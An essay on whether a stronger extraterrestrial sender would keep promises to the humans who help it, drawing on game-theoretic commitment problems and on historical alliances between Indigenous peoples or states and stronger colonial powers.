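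A visiting civilization might value human consent if it had to answer to other civilizations or to opponents at home. Baum and colleagues discuss the Zoo Hypothesis, the idea that older civilizations stay hidden and treat Earth like a wildlife preserve. If those civilizations had a rule against interfering, a visitor that wanted to land might need an invitation, or something it could pass off as one. The visitors might also disagree among themselves. A faction that wanted the solar system's resources could cite a human request for protection to justify its actions to its opponents. There is no evidence that such rules or factions exist, but consent is one of the few things a visitor could want from humans that machines could not supply except by forging it.

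People might also be interesting in themselves. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out to Sagan that seals and sea lions can balance a rubber ball on their noses, which is part of the reason we keep them in captivity. Shklovskii and Sagan suggested that humans might have some equally rare talent without knowing it. Baum and colleagues add that extraterrestrials might want converts to their beliefs, customers for their products or pets. Machines couldn't replace converts, because a missionary's purpose is to convert people. None of these uses involves a task that ends, so people would be useful for as long as the visitors stayed interested, which could be a very long time or only a few months.

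### When the need is real

A distant sender needs human help if it wants something done here, people can do it, and its own machines can't arrive soon enough. The last condition depends on the speed of its ships. Suppose a civilization starts sending signals and ships in every direction at the same time. After time t, the signals fill a sphere of radius ct, where c is the speed of light, and ships of speed v fill a smaller sphere of radius vt. The share of the larger sphere that has signals but no ships is 1 − (v/c)³. This is about 88 per cent for ships at half the speed of light, 27 per cent at nine-tenths and 3 per cent at 99 per cent. Turchin therefore thinks a message of this kind would be useless to a civilization whose ships travelled at nearly the speed of light.

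One goal Turchin lists for such a sender is having a base ready before its spacecraft arrive. If the sender were 1,000 light years away and its ships travelled at half the speed of light, they would arrive 1,000 years after the message, and people could be useful to the sender during that time. The sender could stop needing them much sooner if the first thing they built was a machine that could do the rest of the work.

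A visitor already here would need people if it lacked machines or wanted human consent, beliefs or company. A shortage of machines would probably be temporary. Consent could matter for longer if other civilizations kept watching, but if they checked only once, the visitor would no longer need it afterward.

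## Why a stronger partner might break its promise after the work is done

Suppose people have built what the sender asked for, and it works. The sender still owes them its side of the bargain but needs nothing more from them. If it would now gain by breaking its promise, people could have foreseen this before they started, so they had little reason to believe the promise even if the sender meant it. This difficulty in making a promise believable is called a commitment problem.

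### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that among people living without a government, whoever does their part of an agreement first "has no assurance the other will performe after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition and greed (chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*). He can think of only two things that strengthen a promise: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to. He considers such pride too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power. In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he adds that fear works only if the punishment is greater than the expected gain from breaking the promise.

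A simple model applies this to contact. Let h be the value to the sender of the help it still expects, s be the penalties others would impose for a betrayal, and c be what the sender loses by keeping its promise, including anything it gives up by leaving people alone. A purely self-interested sender keeps its promise as long as h + s is at least c.

| Situation | h | s | c | Keeps its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
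| The work is under way | 10 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| The work is finished | 0 | 0 | 3 | No |
| The work is finished, but others would punish a betrayal | 0 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| As above, but the sender has come to fear its helpers | 0 | 5 | 8 | No |

The sender has the same character in every row. Only its circumstances change.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), separates the problem of broken promises from the problem of hidden intentions. States often go to war because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. But they may also fail to make a deal when they understand each other perfectly and their motives never change. Fearon's example is two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can believe the other's promise of peace, although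 both know exactly what the other wants.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often solve this by cooperating for as long as the other side does. This doesn't work for the gunslingers, because the victim of a betrayal may not be alive to retaliate. It also wouldn't work for people facing a sender that could kill them all, however long the two sides had worked together. If the worst the sender could do was stop sending medical advice, people could respond by refusing its next request, but only if it had one.

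The problem also harms honest senders. If people expect the sender to break its word once they finish the work, they may refuse to start, and both sides lose a bargain that would have suited them. Even a sincere sender would therefore have a reason to bind itself to its promise, or to hide how little it will need people later.

### When the work itself shifts the balance

Enlisting help often makes the sender stronger, and once the work is done, the sender no longer needs the help. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power can make peaceful bargains impossible even when nobody is hiding anything. A party that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise to live on less than it could soon take by force, so the most it can credibly offer the other side is what would be left after it took that much.

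For example, suppose a small probe has landed and wants help to build a factory. If people attacked it today, they would have a 70 per cent chance of destroying it, but only a 10 per cent chance once the factory is running. A fight at either time would destroy a fifth of everything the two sides are competing for, and the winner would take the rest.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the total. If they wait, the probe will be able to expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, from a fight. It won't settle for less, so people can count on at most 28 per cent and do better by attacking now. Yet a permanent split of 65 per cent for people and 35 per cent for the probe would be better for both than a fight today, from which the probe can expect only 24 per cent. The probe can offer this split sincerely, but it will have reason to demand more once it has the factory.

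If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition for war in this kind of case is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the share that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth, any shift of more than 25 percentage points meets the condition, and the factory produces a shift of 60. Fearon stresses that the side losing ground fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

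In signal-only contact, people can refuse to build the machine instead of fighting. They would lose only the benefits of the deal, so a smaller shift in power could be enough to make refusing the better choice, provided they saw the shift coming.

A patient sender might avoid alarming anyone by asking for little at a time. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its rival slightly stronger. If power shifts smoothly, the two states never fight, because the rival makes a series of growing demands, each of which leaves the other state no better off fighting than giving in. Bargaining can break down if one concession makes the rival suddenly much stronger, as giving up a mountain pass might. The sender's equivalent of the pass would be the first machine that could repair and copy itself without people. A sender that understood this might spread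 the machine's parts over many harmless-looking projects.

Fearon mentions that the rising side could solve this problem by giving away some of its new strength. For instance, the probe could let people keep control of the factory's power supply. This would help only if people could tell that the factory had no other source of power.

### Safety in needing allies

Hobbes considered an objection from a character he calls the fool, who says it is reasonable to break a promise whenever this benefits the person who made it, particularly if the gain is large enough to put that person beyond others' power. Hobbes replied that nobody can survive alone. Someone who "thinks it reason to deceive those that help him" can rely only on his own strength, since others would accept him as an ally only by mistake. Hobbes also thought it reasonable to keep a promise once the other side has done its part, and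 a sender whose helpers have finished is in that position.

This reply depends on people being roughly equal. In *Leviathan*, even the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others. A sender with a big enough lead might have nothing to fear from its former helpers and no use for allies, and it would then be in the position the fool had in mind, where breaking a promise benefits the one who breaks it.

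A sender that did need allies might spare people it could easily destroy. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled rulers who can purge one another. In their model, any group with more than half of a coalition's total power can remove the other members. Everyone wants to survive, and survivors prefer to share with fewer people. Nobody can make a binding promise to stop after the first purge.

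In a group of three members, A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, no member has more than half the total of 12, but any two together do. If A and B removed C, B would then remove A, because B is stronger. If A and C removed B, C would then remove A. If B and C removed A, C would then remove B. The weaker member of any pair would be removed next, so it refuses to join, and all three survive without needing to trust each other.

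*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, reports that a similar balance is typical of many real regimes, where factions coexist because none can defeat the others. But the balance often fails. The survey cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002.

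If a sender with a power of 13 joins the three members, the total is 25 and the sender has more than half on its own. It can remove all the others at once, leaving no one who could later remove it. If its power were 10, the others could remove it, since together they would have 12 out of 22 and would be safe from one another afterwards.

Humanity might also be too weak for the balance to protect it. Suppose three alien civilizations have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and humanity has a power of 0.001. The three can remove humanity and remain in balance, because the balance doesn't depend on humanity's power. In the model they do remove it, because each gains a slightly larger share, but the gain is so small that a minor drawback or a mild scruple would be enough to stop them.

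### Fear, competition and loss of interest

Fear could give a sender a reason to harm people, even if no longer needing them does not. In chapter 3 of *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli gives the rule that "he who is the cause of another becoming powerful is ruined". His example is Louis XII of France, who strengthened the Church and Spain in Italy and then lost his own position there. Machiavelli reasons that a helper must have used either cleverness or force, and the person who has risen to power distrusts both.

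People who had built the sender's machine might know how to take it apart, or how to build another for a rival, although it is not obvious that a much more advanced sender would distrust them in this way. Paying them with advanced technology could make them more dangerous still. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens*, calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft moving at half the speed of light has as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the explosive power of all the world's nuclear weapons. Korhonen thinks the civilizations most likely to attack out of fear are those confined to one planetary system, since a few such impacts could destroy them. Such a civilization might come to regret teaching us to build fast spacecraft in return for our help.

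Each side might also attack because it expects the other to attack first, a situation called a Hobbesian trap. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) applies this idea to contact between civilizations. Korhonen compares the situation to the early Cold War. In 1954, a study group working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to threaten the United States. The proposal failed partly for moral and political reasons and partly because the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated.

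Korhonen concludes that preventive attacks between civilizations are unlikely, because attacking a civilization that could retaliate is too risky and attacking one that could never become a threat is pointless. The essay *Colder Wars* takes the opposite view, that mutual deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. Humanity seems to fall between Korhonen's two cases, since it can't retaliate now but might be able to in a few centuries. A sender that feared this would want to act early.

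Korhonen also points out that a hostile civilization a billion years old could have stationed machines in most planetary systems long ago and would have been foolish to wait until its victims developed technology. This is a good argument against the idea that an old civilization simply wants us dead. The argument is weaker if the civilization wanted something built, because it would have had to wait for people who could build it.

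The other main motive is competition for resources. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence, and that it would endanger us for two reasons. First, under the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations hide from one another or strike first because they can't trust each other. Second, such an intelligence might be colonizing the galaxy. A colonizer could want the material people live on even if it didn't fear or hate them.

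A sender that has merely lost interest is less dangerous, though how much less depends on what it promised. It can keep a promise to leave Earth alone by doing nothing, but if it agreed to supply fuel or medicine for a thousand years, every delivery uses its resources, and it may stop. Loss of interest therefore leads most naturally to neglect, while fear and competition better explain why a sender would subjugate or kill humans.

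The sender's interest in humanity might also last. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an advanced civilization would want to remove threats, but also to gather information from inhabited planets. Any fixed set of facts about Earth would run out, but living people keep producing new ones, so h might never fall to zero. The sender could still collect this information without treating people well.

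### What might hold the sender to its word

The most obvious outside penalty for betrayal is a damaged reputation. Other civilizations that learned of it might refuse to deal with the sender or even attack it. According to an article in Nautilus, neighbours who saw an act of aggression might join the battle. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilization nearby would be evidence of many more that we haven't observed. They argue that the existence of these others could keep the two sides out of a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks for fear that the other will attack first. The sender would presumably also conclude that others exist, and would have to consider whether they might see the betrayal.

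But the others would have to find out, care and be able to respond. They might not see the betrayal of a much weaker species as a warning about how the sender would treat them, just as people don't stop trusting a farmer because he slaughters his pigs.

Distance weakens the penalty further. Suppose a punishment would mean a loss of 500 for the sender, with a 1 per cent chance that anyone will find out and act. The expected penalty is then 5, as in the third row of the table. If the nearest civilization able to act is 1,000 light years away, the news takes 1,000 years to arrive and any ships take at least another 1,000 to reach the sender. A sender that gives losses 0.1 per cent less weight for every year of delay would count that 5 as about 0.7, which is less than the 3 it would lose by keeping its promise. A sender that cared about the distant future as much as the present would still count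 the full 5.

The sender may not have a single reputation to protect, either. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* criticizes the assumption that a civilization is one rational actor, since those we talk to might represent different institutions within it. One institution could break a promise that another had made and leave others to bear the consequences. But a faction whose standing at home depended on the agreement might defend it.

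Korhonen adds that an attempt to exterminate a species might leave survivors or witnesses who would become a threat later. This risk is a reason not to attack, but a sender that had already decided to betray people could see it as a reason to leave none. Machiavelli advised princes that "men ought either to be well treated or crushed", because people can avenge a light injury but not a severe one.

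Another reason to hope for good faith is that a stronger partner might lose almost nothing by sparing us. Korhonen calls one planet a trivial gain for a civilization that can live in space. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so even a civilization that wanted all the rest could let us keep our share and lose very little. However, if h and s are both zero, the model predicts betrayal no matter how small that loss is, so the result is the same when c is 0.001 as when c is 3.

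Keeping the promise may also take more than one planet's share of sunlight, because a sender that thought people might become dangerous would have to keep guarding against them. Powell notes that states may prefer fighting when the long-run cost of deterring an enemy is higher than the expected cost of eliminating it. If guarding against humanity took 1 unit of resources a year and destroying it took 10,000, destruction would use fewer resources for a sender that planned more than 10,000 years ahead and gave future resources full weight. A more patient sender would care more about its reputation, but it would also give more weight to the resources needed for guarding.

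Care for others would help most when keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. A sender that valued human lives even slightly would have a reason to keep its promise even if we were no longer useful and no one was watching. If c were 0.001, concern worth 0.002 would be enough. The pride in keeping one's word that Hobbes described could have the same effect. How likely an advanced civilization is to have such motives is a separate question.

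Trade seems to give a stronger partner a reason to keep its promise even if it isn't kind. Korhonen argues that comparative advantage should hold even between civilizations with immense differences in development, so both can gain from exchange. This argument is correct within limits. In the earlier mining example, hiring a human crew for 10 hours frees one of the sender's machines for an hour of other work.

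But the sender won't pay the crew more than that machine-hour is worth to it. While machines are scarce, an hour of a machine's time might be worth 100 meals. If the crew and their families eat 20 meals in the time the job takes, they can live well. Once the sender has built many more machines, an hour might be worth only 2 meals. The sender could still offer 1 meal for the job and both sides would gain, but the crew and their families can't live on one meal.

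The crew could turn down the job and grow their own food. The theory shows only that people need not be worse off than they would be without trade, and people who can feed themselves would be safe as long as they kept their land. Suppose a farm yields food worth 100 to its owners, but the sender could use the land to produce power worth 10,000. The sender could buy the farm for 1,000, which would leave both sides better off. But if it could seize the farm at a cost of 50, it would save 950. Comparative advantage shows that trading can be better than not trading, but a sender strong enough to take what it wants has reason to trade only if trading is also better than theft.

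## What happened to peoples who allied with stronger newcomers

Writers who warn about contact with aliens often cite the example of Christopher Columbus. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Enigma of Contact* (2010), thought an alien visit would go much as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. Billingham and Benford cite this comparison in arguing for a pause on sending messages to the stars until there is an international consensus about the risks. In *The Third Chimpanzee* (1991), Jared Diamond compared the message astronomers sent in 1974 from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to the Inca emperor Atahualpa telling his Spanish captors about the riches of his capital.

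Atahualpa also made a bargain with those captors, offering a room full of gold for his freedom. In 1533 the Spaniards took the gold and executed him. He was a prisoner with little choice, but other people helped newcomers more or less willingly. When Columbus's ship the *Santa María* ran aground off Hispaniola in 1492, a Taíno chief named Guacanagarí sent people to help unload it, and he later supported Columbus in a war against other chiefs. The Spaniards still demanded tribute from the Taíno. According to the chronicler Bartolomé de las Casas, Guacanagarí died a fugitive in the mountains.

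Peoples who allied with stronger newcomers resemble people enlisted by a sender more closely than the victims of a plain invasion do. Harrison (2015), in *Encountering extraterrestrial intelligence*, criticizes many standard histories for portraying the winning side's leaders too favorably and neglecting its allies and its luck.

### Six alliances

| Ally and stronger partner | What the partner promised | What the ally supplied | How long it lasted | How it ended |
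|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala and Spain | Freedom from tribute and a share of the gains, by the Tlaxcalans' account | Warriors, porters, food, refuge | 1519–1821 | Tlaxcala kept some privileges until Mexican independence |
| Wampanoag and Plymouth | Peace, and help against attackers | Food, farming knowledge, land | 1621–1675 | War, death and enslavement |
| Mohegans and the New England colonies | Support against rivals | Warriors, scouts, land | 1637–1676, more loosely afterwards | The Mohegans survived but lost most of their land |
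| Iroquois nations and Britain | Protection of land, repair of losses | Warriors | 1775–1783, with later revivals | Britain ceded their land to the United States |
| Awadh and the East India Company | Defence | Money, soldiers, land | 1765–1856 | Annexation |
| Nepal and Britain | Peace within smaller borders | Soldiers | 1816–1947 | Nepal remained independent |

In 1519, Tlaxcala was a confederation of city-states in central Mexico, surrounded by the Aztec Empire. The Tlaxcalans fought Hernán Cortés's expedition and then joined it. They had tens of thousands of warriors but had never been able to defeat the empire, and Cortés had only a few hundred Spaniards. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Tlaxcalans then carried the parts of thirteen small ships over the mountains for the siege that took the city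 in 1521.

Tlaxcalans later testified that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute and control of several neighbouring towns. They never got the towns, and they had to send the Spanish crown maize every year. But the crown exempted them from the encomienda, a system that gave individual Spaniards the right to a community's labour and tribute, and in 1535 it granted Tlaxcala the title of city. The city's council kept reminding the crown of the Tlaxcalans' help, and commissioned a painted cloth that showed the conquest in 87 scenes and emphasized their part in it.

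The Wampanoag leader Ousamequin, whom the English called Massasoit, made a treaty with the Plymouth colony in March 1621. About half the colonists had died over the winter. A few years earlier, an epidemic had killed most of the people in many Wampanoag coastal villages but largely spared their rivals, the Narragansett. The colonists learned to grow maize, and the peace held for 54 years. By 1675, however, New England had more than 50,000 English inhabitants, who wanted more land and had little need for Wampanoag advice. After Plymouth hanged three Wampanoag men for murder, Ousamequin's son Metacom went to war. The colonists and their Native allies killed him the next year, and the colonists sold many captives into slavery.

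Some of those Native allies were Mohegans. Under their leader Uncas, they had already helped the English in 1637 against the Pequots, a stronger people to whom they had paid tribute. The English and their allies killed hundreds of Pequots in one morning, and the peace terms forbade the survivors to call themselves Pequots. The Mohegans did much better while the colonists still had enemies nearby. Afterwards, Connecticut took most of their land. The Mohegans sued and took the case as far as the king's Privy Council in London, but lost. They still live in Connecticut, and the United States has recognized them as a tribe since 1994.

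The Iroquois, a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State, had handled Europeans better than almost any other people. In a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), the anthropologist Douglas Raybeck describes how they took the firearms and tools they wanted, turned away missionaries and played the French and English off against each other. This strategy became much harder after Britain conquered French Canada. In the American War of Independence, most of the Iroquois nations fought for Britain, which had tried to keep settlers east of the Appalachian Mountains and had promised one of the nations, the Mohawks, to make up for their losses.

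American troops burned about forty Iroquois towns in 1779. Four years later, in the Treaty of Paris, Britain ceded the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States. The treaty didn't mention the Native people living there. Iroquois leaders told the British commander at Fort Niagara that the king couldn't give away land he didn't own. Britain then granted a large tract in Canada to those willing to move, so it didn't abandon them completely. But in 1794, when American troops defeated a group of western nations that Britain had been encouraging, the garrison of a nearby British fort kept its gates shut against the retreating warriors.

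Siding with the Americans in the Revolutionary War would not have saved the Iroquois. The Oneidas, another nation in the confederacy, mostly fought on the American side, and the Americans promised to protect their land. New York State bought nearly all of it anyway. The Oneidas' holdings in the state fell from several million acres before the war to 32 acres by 1920.

Awadh, a rich state in northern India, became an ally of the British East India Company in 1765, the year after losing a battle to it. The Company agreed to defend Awadh, and Awadh's rulers paid for the troops. The bill kept growing, and in 1801 the Company took about half of Awadh's territory in place of payment. Later rulers lent the Company large sums, partly for its war against Nepal. In 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed the rest of Awadh on the grounds that its king governed badly.

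Nepal lost a war against Britain's East India Company in 1816, along with about a third of its territory. But it had won several battles first, and its soldiers impressed British officers so much that they began recruiting them. In 1857 a rebellion spread across northern India, with Awadh as one of its main centres. Nepal sent thousands of troops, who helped Britain retake Awadh's capital, Lucknow. As a reward, Britain returned a strip of lowland that the Company had taken from Nepal in 1816 and then given to Awadh to settle a loan. In 1923 Britain formally recognized Nepal's independence.

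### Did the newcomers plan to betray their allies?

The most famous deception in these stories, in which Cortés let the Aztec ruler Moctezuma believe he was the returning god Quetzalcoatl, probably never happened. Raybeck repeats the account, but many historians now doubt it because it appears only in writings from well after the conquest, and Cortés doesn't mention the god in his letters to the Spanish king.

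Those letters contain better evidence of bad faith. Cortés told the king he was glad that Tlaxcala and the Aztecs hated each other, because this would help him subdue them both. He had been privately assuring each side that he valued its friendship more than the other's. So Cortés was deceiving the Tlaxcalans almost from the beginning, yet they kept more of what they had than most of the other peoples in the table. His intentions mattered less than the crown's later interest in loyal subjects who could help it against other Native peoples and check its own colonists. In 1591, for instance, hundreds of Tlaxcalan families moved north to settle a dangerous frontier for Spain, in return for further privileges.

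The newcomers at Plymouth and in Awadh probably didn't plan from the outset to turn on their allies. The Plymouth colonists were half-starved in 1621 and weren't planning a war for 1675, and the people who signed the Awadh treaty of 1765 were long dead by 1856. Over time, the stronger side came to need its partner less and had more to gain by taking over. This is the same commitment problem, spread over two or three generations.

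Stronger newcomers didn't always abandon allies because they needed them less. Awadh was still supplying a large share of the Company's soldiers when Dalhousie annexed it. The Company expected to gain more by collecting Awadh's taxes itself, but that judgment looked worse a year later, when many of those soldiers rebelled. Britain abandoned its Iroquois allies because it wanted peace with the United States and gave up their land as part of the settlement. People who helped an alien civilization against a rival could lose out in the same way, even if they had done nothing to disappoint it.

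Deception also began partway through the alliance with Awadh. In 1837 the governor-general made a treaty with the king that would have let the Company take over the administration if he governed badly, while leaving him his throne and any surplus revenue. The Company's directors in London rejected it. The king learned only that he no longer had to pay for some extra troops, so for years he believed the treaty protected him. Nobody had intended to deceive him when the alliance began, or even when the treaty was drafted.

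James Cook's first Pacific voyage, which began in 1768, shows that the people who make contact can have different aims from those who sent them. David Shorter, Kim TallBear and William Lempert discuss the voyage in *First contact with aliens could easily end in genocide, scholars warn* (Live Science, 2023). The Royal Society wanted Cook to watch Venus cross the Sun from Tahiti and strictly forbade colonial ventures, but the Crown ordered him to map and claim territory on the way back. Lempert writes that the landings in New Zealand and Australia began centuries of violent dispossession. A Tahitian who questioned the expedition's astronomers could have received honest answers and still learned almost nothing about what would follow.

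### What the allies wanted

At least some of these allies knowingly pursued their own aims. The Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and they did. Uncas wanted to be free of the Pequots and then to weaken the Narragansett, and the English helped him do both. Ousamequin needed a counterweight to the Narragansett more urgently than he needed to worry about a few dozen sick colonists, and as he saw it, he was using the colonists.

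The allies also argued among themselves about the alliance. Xicotencatl the Younger, a Tlaxcalan general whose father was one of the leaders who had made it, distrusted the Spaniards throughout, and Cortés had him hanged in 1521.

Raybeck concludes that people should assess newcomers accurately and not let them exploit existing divisions. He expects that many nations would try to monopolize dealings with extraterrestrials, and that this would be one of humanity's greatest problems. His advice seems right for humanity as a whole, but it would have been strange advice for the Tlaxcalans, who allied with Cortés because the Aztecs were their enemies. If they had refused him, they would still have been surrounded by the Aztecs, and another neighbour might have accepted his offer. Several of these alliances were reasonable given the realistic alternatives, even though they ended badly. A country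 that feared its rivals today could reason the same way about an offer from extraterrestrials.

The allies who lasted longest were useful in ways that the stronger side couldn't easily replace or seize. Nepal's rulers kept most foreigners out. Their country was difficult to invade and unattractive to British settlers, and Britain could recruit Nepalese soldiers more cheaply by staying on good terms than by conquest. Nepal also lay between British India and Tibet, so Britain valued it as a friendly neighbour. Tlaxcala instead relied on a distant king, who had his own reasons to restrain the local Spaniards, and on a council that knew how to petition him. The Mohegans also petitioned London, but the authorities there sided with the colonists.

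### The part played by disease and settlers

Epidemics that the newcomers had not planned did much of the damage. *Stranger danger* (Hickman and Boatright, 2017) puts the fall in the Native population of the Americas at up to 90 per cent. Smallpox reached Tlaxcala in 1520 and killed Maxixcatl, one of the leaders who had welcomed Cortés. Disease weakened the allies just when the balance of power was moving against them, and it emptied land that settlers then occupied. In New England the settlers' numbers were probably decisive. As more colonists arrived, they had less need of the Wampanoag as allies and found it more inconvenient to have them as neighbours.

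Awadh faced far less of either problem. Few British people settled there, and its population had lived with the same diseases as Europe for centuries. It still lost its independence, through debt, dependence on foreign troops and a partner that could rewrite the terms. Awadh is therefore a better guide than Plymouth to how a sender might treat us if it had no use for our farmland and couldn't infect us. Disease and settlement may not have been necessary for betrayal, but they made it far more destructive. Most of Awadh's people exchanged one government for another, whereas many of the Wampanoag lost their homes, their freedom or their lives.

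### How far the comparison reaches

Some of the strongest advocates of the comparison want to reverse it. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement* (Atalay, Lempert and colleagues, 2021), four scholars invited to advise the listening project Breakthrough Listen cast the astronomers as the explorers. They point to the disease, death and destruction that followed almost every European contact in the Americas. They ask searchers to publish their intentions and ethical principles, and to accept that any form of life has a right to refuse contact. Sonya Atalay, one of the four, adds that good intentions can end in disaster if nobody thinks carefully about their effects.

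Atalay and colleagues also object to calling whole civilizations "advanced", because a society that excels at long-range signalling or space travel needn't excel at anything else. Europeans judged peoples without writing to be inferior overall, and used that judgment to justify forcing them into servitude. Humans could make the reverse mistake by assuming that a civilization with better machines must also have better judgment or a better character. Lempert goes further and suggests that Western writers who tell stories of murderous aliens are projecting the behavior of colonizers onto them, in which case Hawking's warning reflects European history more than how aliens would behave.

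The anthropologist Kathryn Denning is more doubtful about drawing lessons at all. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, Denning (2006) observes that scientists who search for extraterrestrials extrapolate much more freely than social scientists do, and tend to pick a single cultural analogy where social scientists would compare many cultures. An anthropologist would say only that one thing might lead to another under a long list of conditions. Denning argues that unless we understand the mechanism behind a historical pattern, we can't know whether it will continue, let alone whether it applies to another species on another world.

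Some of what happened to these allies is more likely to apply to aliens than the rest. Smallpox depended on human biology, and the seizure of New England depended on English farmers wanting fields. But a partner of any anatomy can grow stronger and need its ally less, so this could in principle happen between any two parties that bargain and can't commit themselves to keeping a deal. We don't know whether aliens would bargain in anything like our sense.

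Hickman and Boatright reject an argument they attribute to Denning, that early modern encounters may look less negative in the long run because they produced vibrant mixed societies. They reply that no Tasmanians or Guanches (the original people of the Canary Islands) are around to dispute this. They are wrong about Tasmania, where thousands of Aboriginal people live today, but their objection has force because a later society's achievements don't compensate the people who died while it was forming.

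They also set out how little evidence there is. Their table of encounters covers people meeting people, modern humans meeting Neanderthals, human hunters meeting mammoth-sized prey, and rats meeting other animals on islands. The box for two unrelated species with human-level intelligence is marked "no data". All the recorded encounters ended badly for one side, and all involved physical contact rather than long-distance communication alone.

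Humans on both sides of these alliances belonged to one species, so they could learn each other's languages within months, marry into each other's families and make fairly good guesses about each other's greed and fear. Their shared humanity may also have restrained them a little. In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin (not the Alexey Turchin of the computer-program scenario) argues that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples are much more likely to become genocidal, because killers find it easier to regard such enemies as less than human. Extraterrestrials would already see us as a different species. Peter Turchin adds that even visitors who held all life sacred might destroy our way of life if they found it repugnant.

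The colonists bought furs and food from their allies and sold them metal tools and guns, so each side could see every season whether the other was keeping its word. Contact by signal alone would not allow such a regular check.

The capability gap was also far smaller than the one most writers expect between humans and extraterrestrials. Raybeck tells a story in which a Tlaxcalan war leader tested whether Spaniards were gods by holding one under water until he drowned. Chroniclers tell a very similar story about Puerto Rico, so it may be a legend, but the Tlaxcalans certainly learned in battle that Spaniards could die. The Iroquois mastered European firearms, and the Nepalese beat British troops. A sender thousands of years ahead of us would have less to fear from its helpers than Cortés had from his, though it might need them less.

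The American naval expedition to Japan in 1853 may be a better comparison, since the Americans were only about a century ahead. The retired diplomat Michael Michaud describes how Commodore Matthew Perry forced Japan to open its ports by threatening war and firing blanks from 73 cannons. The two sides talked through interpreters in Dutch. Perry got his treaty without a battle, though he mistakenly believed he had made it with the emperor's representatives. Japan wasn't conquered, and within about two generations it was a world power. However, it had never been an ally of the Americans. It also had a central government, long practice in borrowing from other cultures and advance warning from Dutch traders, and humanity can't count on having any of these.

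If contact is only by signal, we would receive ideas but no visitors. According to the same NASA volume, the historians who advised a NASA project on the cultural side of the search recommended studying how ideas spread between cultures rather than physical encounters, and treating any analogy as a rough guide. Harrison's examples include Europe's adoption of Arabic numerals. That case is reassuring because no one used the numerals to enslave the Europeans who learned them. But a signal could also contain a program, which, unlike numerals, might run by itself once someone had copied it.

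The six alliances in the table are also not a random sample, because historians and astronomers remember the cases that make good stories. A partnership that ended quietly after thirty years of mutual benefit would leave little to write about, and an ally that died out completely may have left no records of its own. We know the Tlaxcalans' side of the conquest largely because they survived and recorded it in paintings. We therefore can't estimate from such cases how often a stronger partner turns on a weaker one.

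Familiar stories could also distort how people respond to a real signal. *What Happens After First Contact* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) summarizes a March 2026 talk in which Denning warned that constant speculation about extraterrestrials shapes how people would interpret an actual discovery. Someone expecting another Columbus might see a trap in a harmless offer, and someone raised on stories of kindly aliens might miss a real trap.

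## Whether an older civilization is likely to be altruistic

A sender that cared even slightly about people might keep an easy promise, but many scientists have expected much more concern than that. In *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), a dialogue with the site's editor, Paul Gilster, Keith Cooper complains of a "myth of wise, kindly aliens" that has grown up around SETI.

Altruism usually means giving something up to help others without expecting a return. People who worked for a sender wouldn't need it to be altruistic, only to pay them as agreed and then leave them unharmed.

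### Would aggressive civilizations destroy themselves?

The best-known argument that a civilization contacting us would be peaceful comes from Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan argued that science gives civilizations the power to take lives on an enormous scale, and that some survive by setting limits on what anyone may do, while others perish. The novelist and physicist David Brin, writing in Cato Unbound, traces this argument to Sagan's warnings about nuclear war. In Brin's account, Sagan generalized from humanity's danger and held that species that didn't cure themselves of aggression would wipe themselves out, so any civilization old enough to contact us would have cured itself.

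Centauri Dreams' *Solar Sail Symposium in July* quotes the physicist Paul Davies, who argues that a truly warlike species would have either destroyed itself long ago or taken over the galaxy. Nobody seems to have taken over the galaxy, so Davies expects old civilizations to have overcome their aggression. His argument leaves out aggressive civilizations that can't travel far or don't care to, and a sender that contacts us only by radio could easily be one of those.

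Even if the survivors are peaceful at home, they may not be kind to outsiders. Cooper points out that a xenophobic civilization could be peaceful among its own kind but malevolent towards life on other planets, and that a dictatorship could be keeping the peace. In a milder example from human history, the British governor-general annexed Awadh more than twenty years after Britain outlawed slavery in most of its empire.

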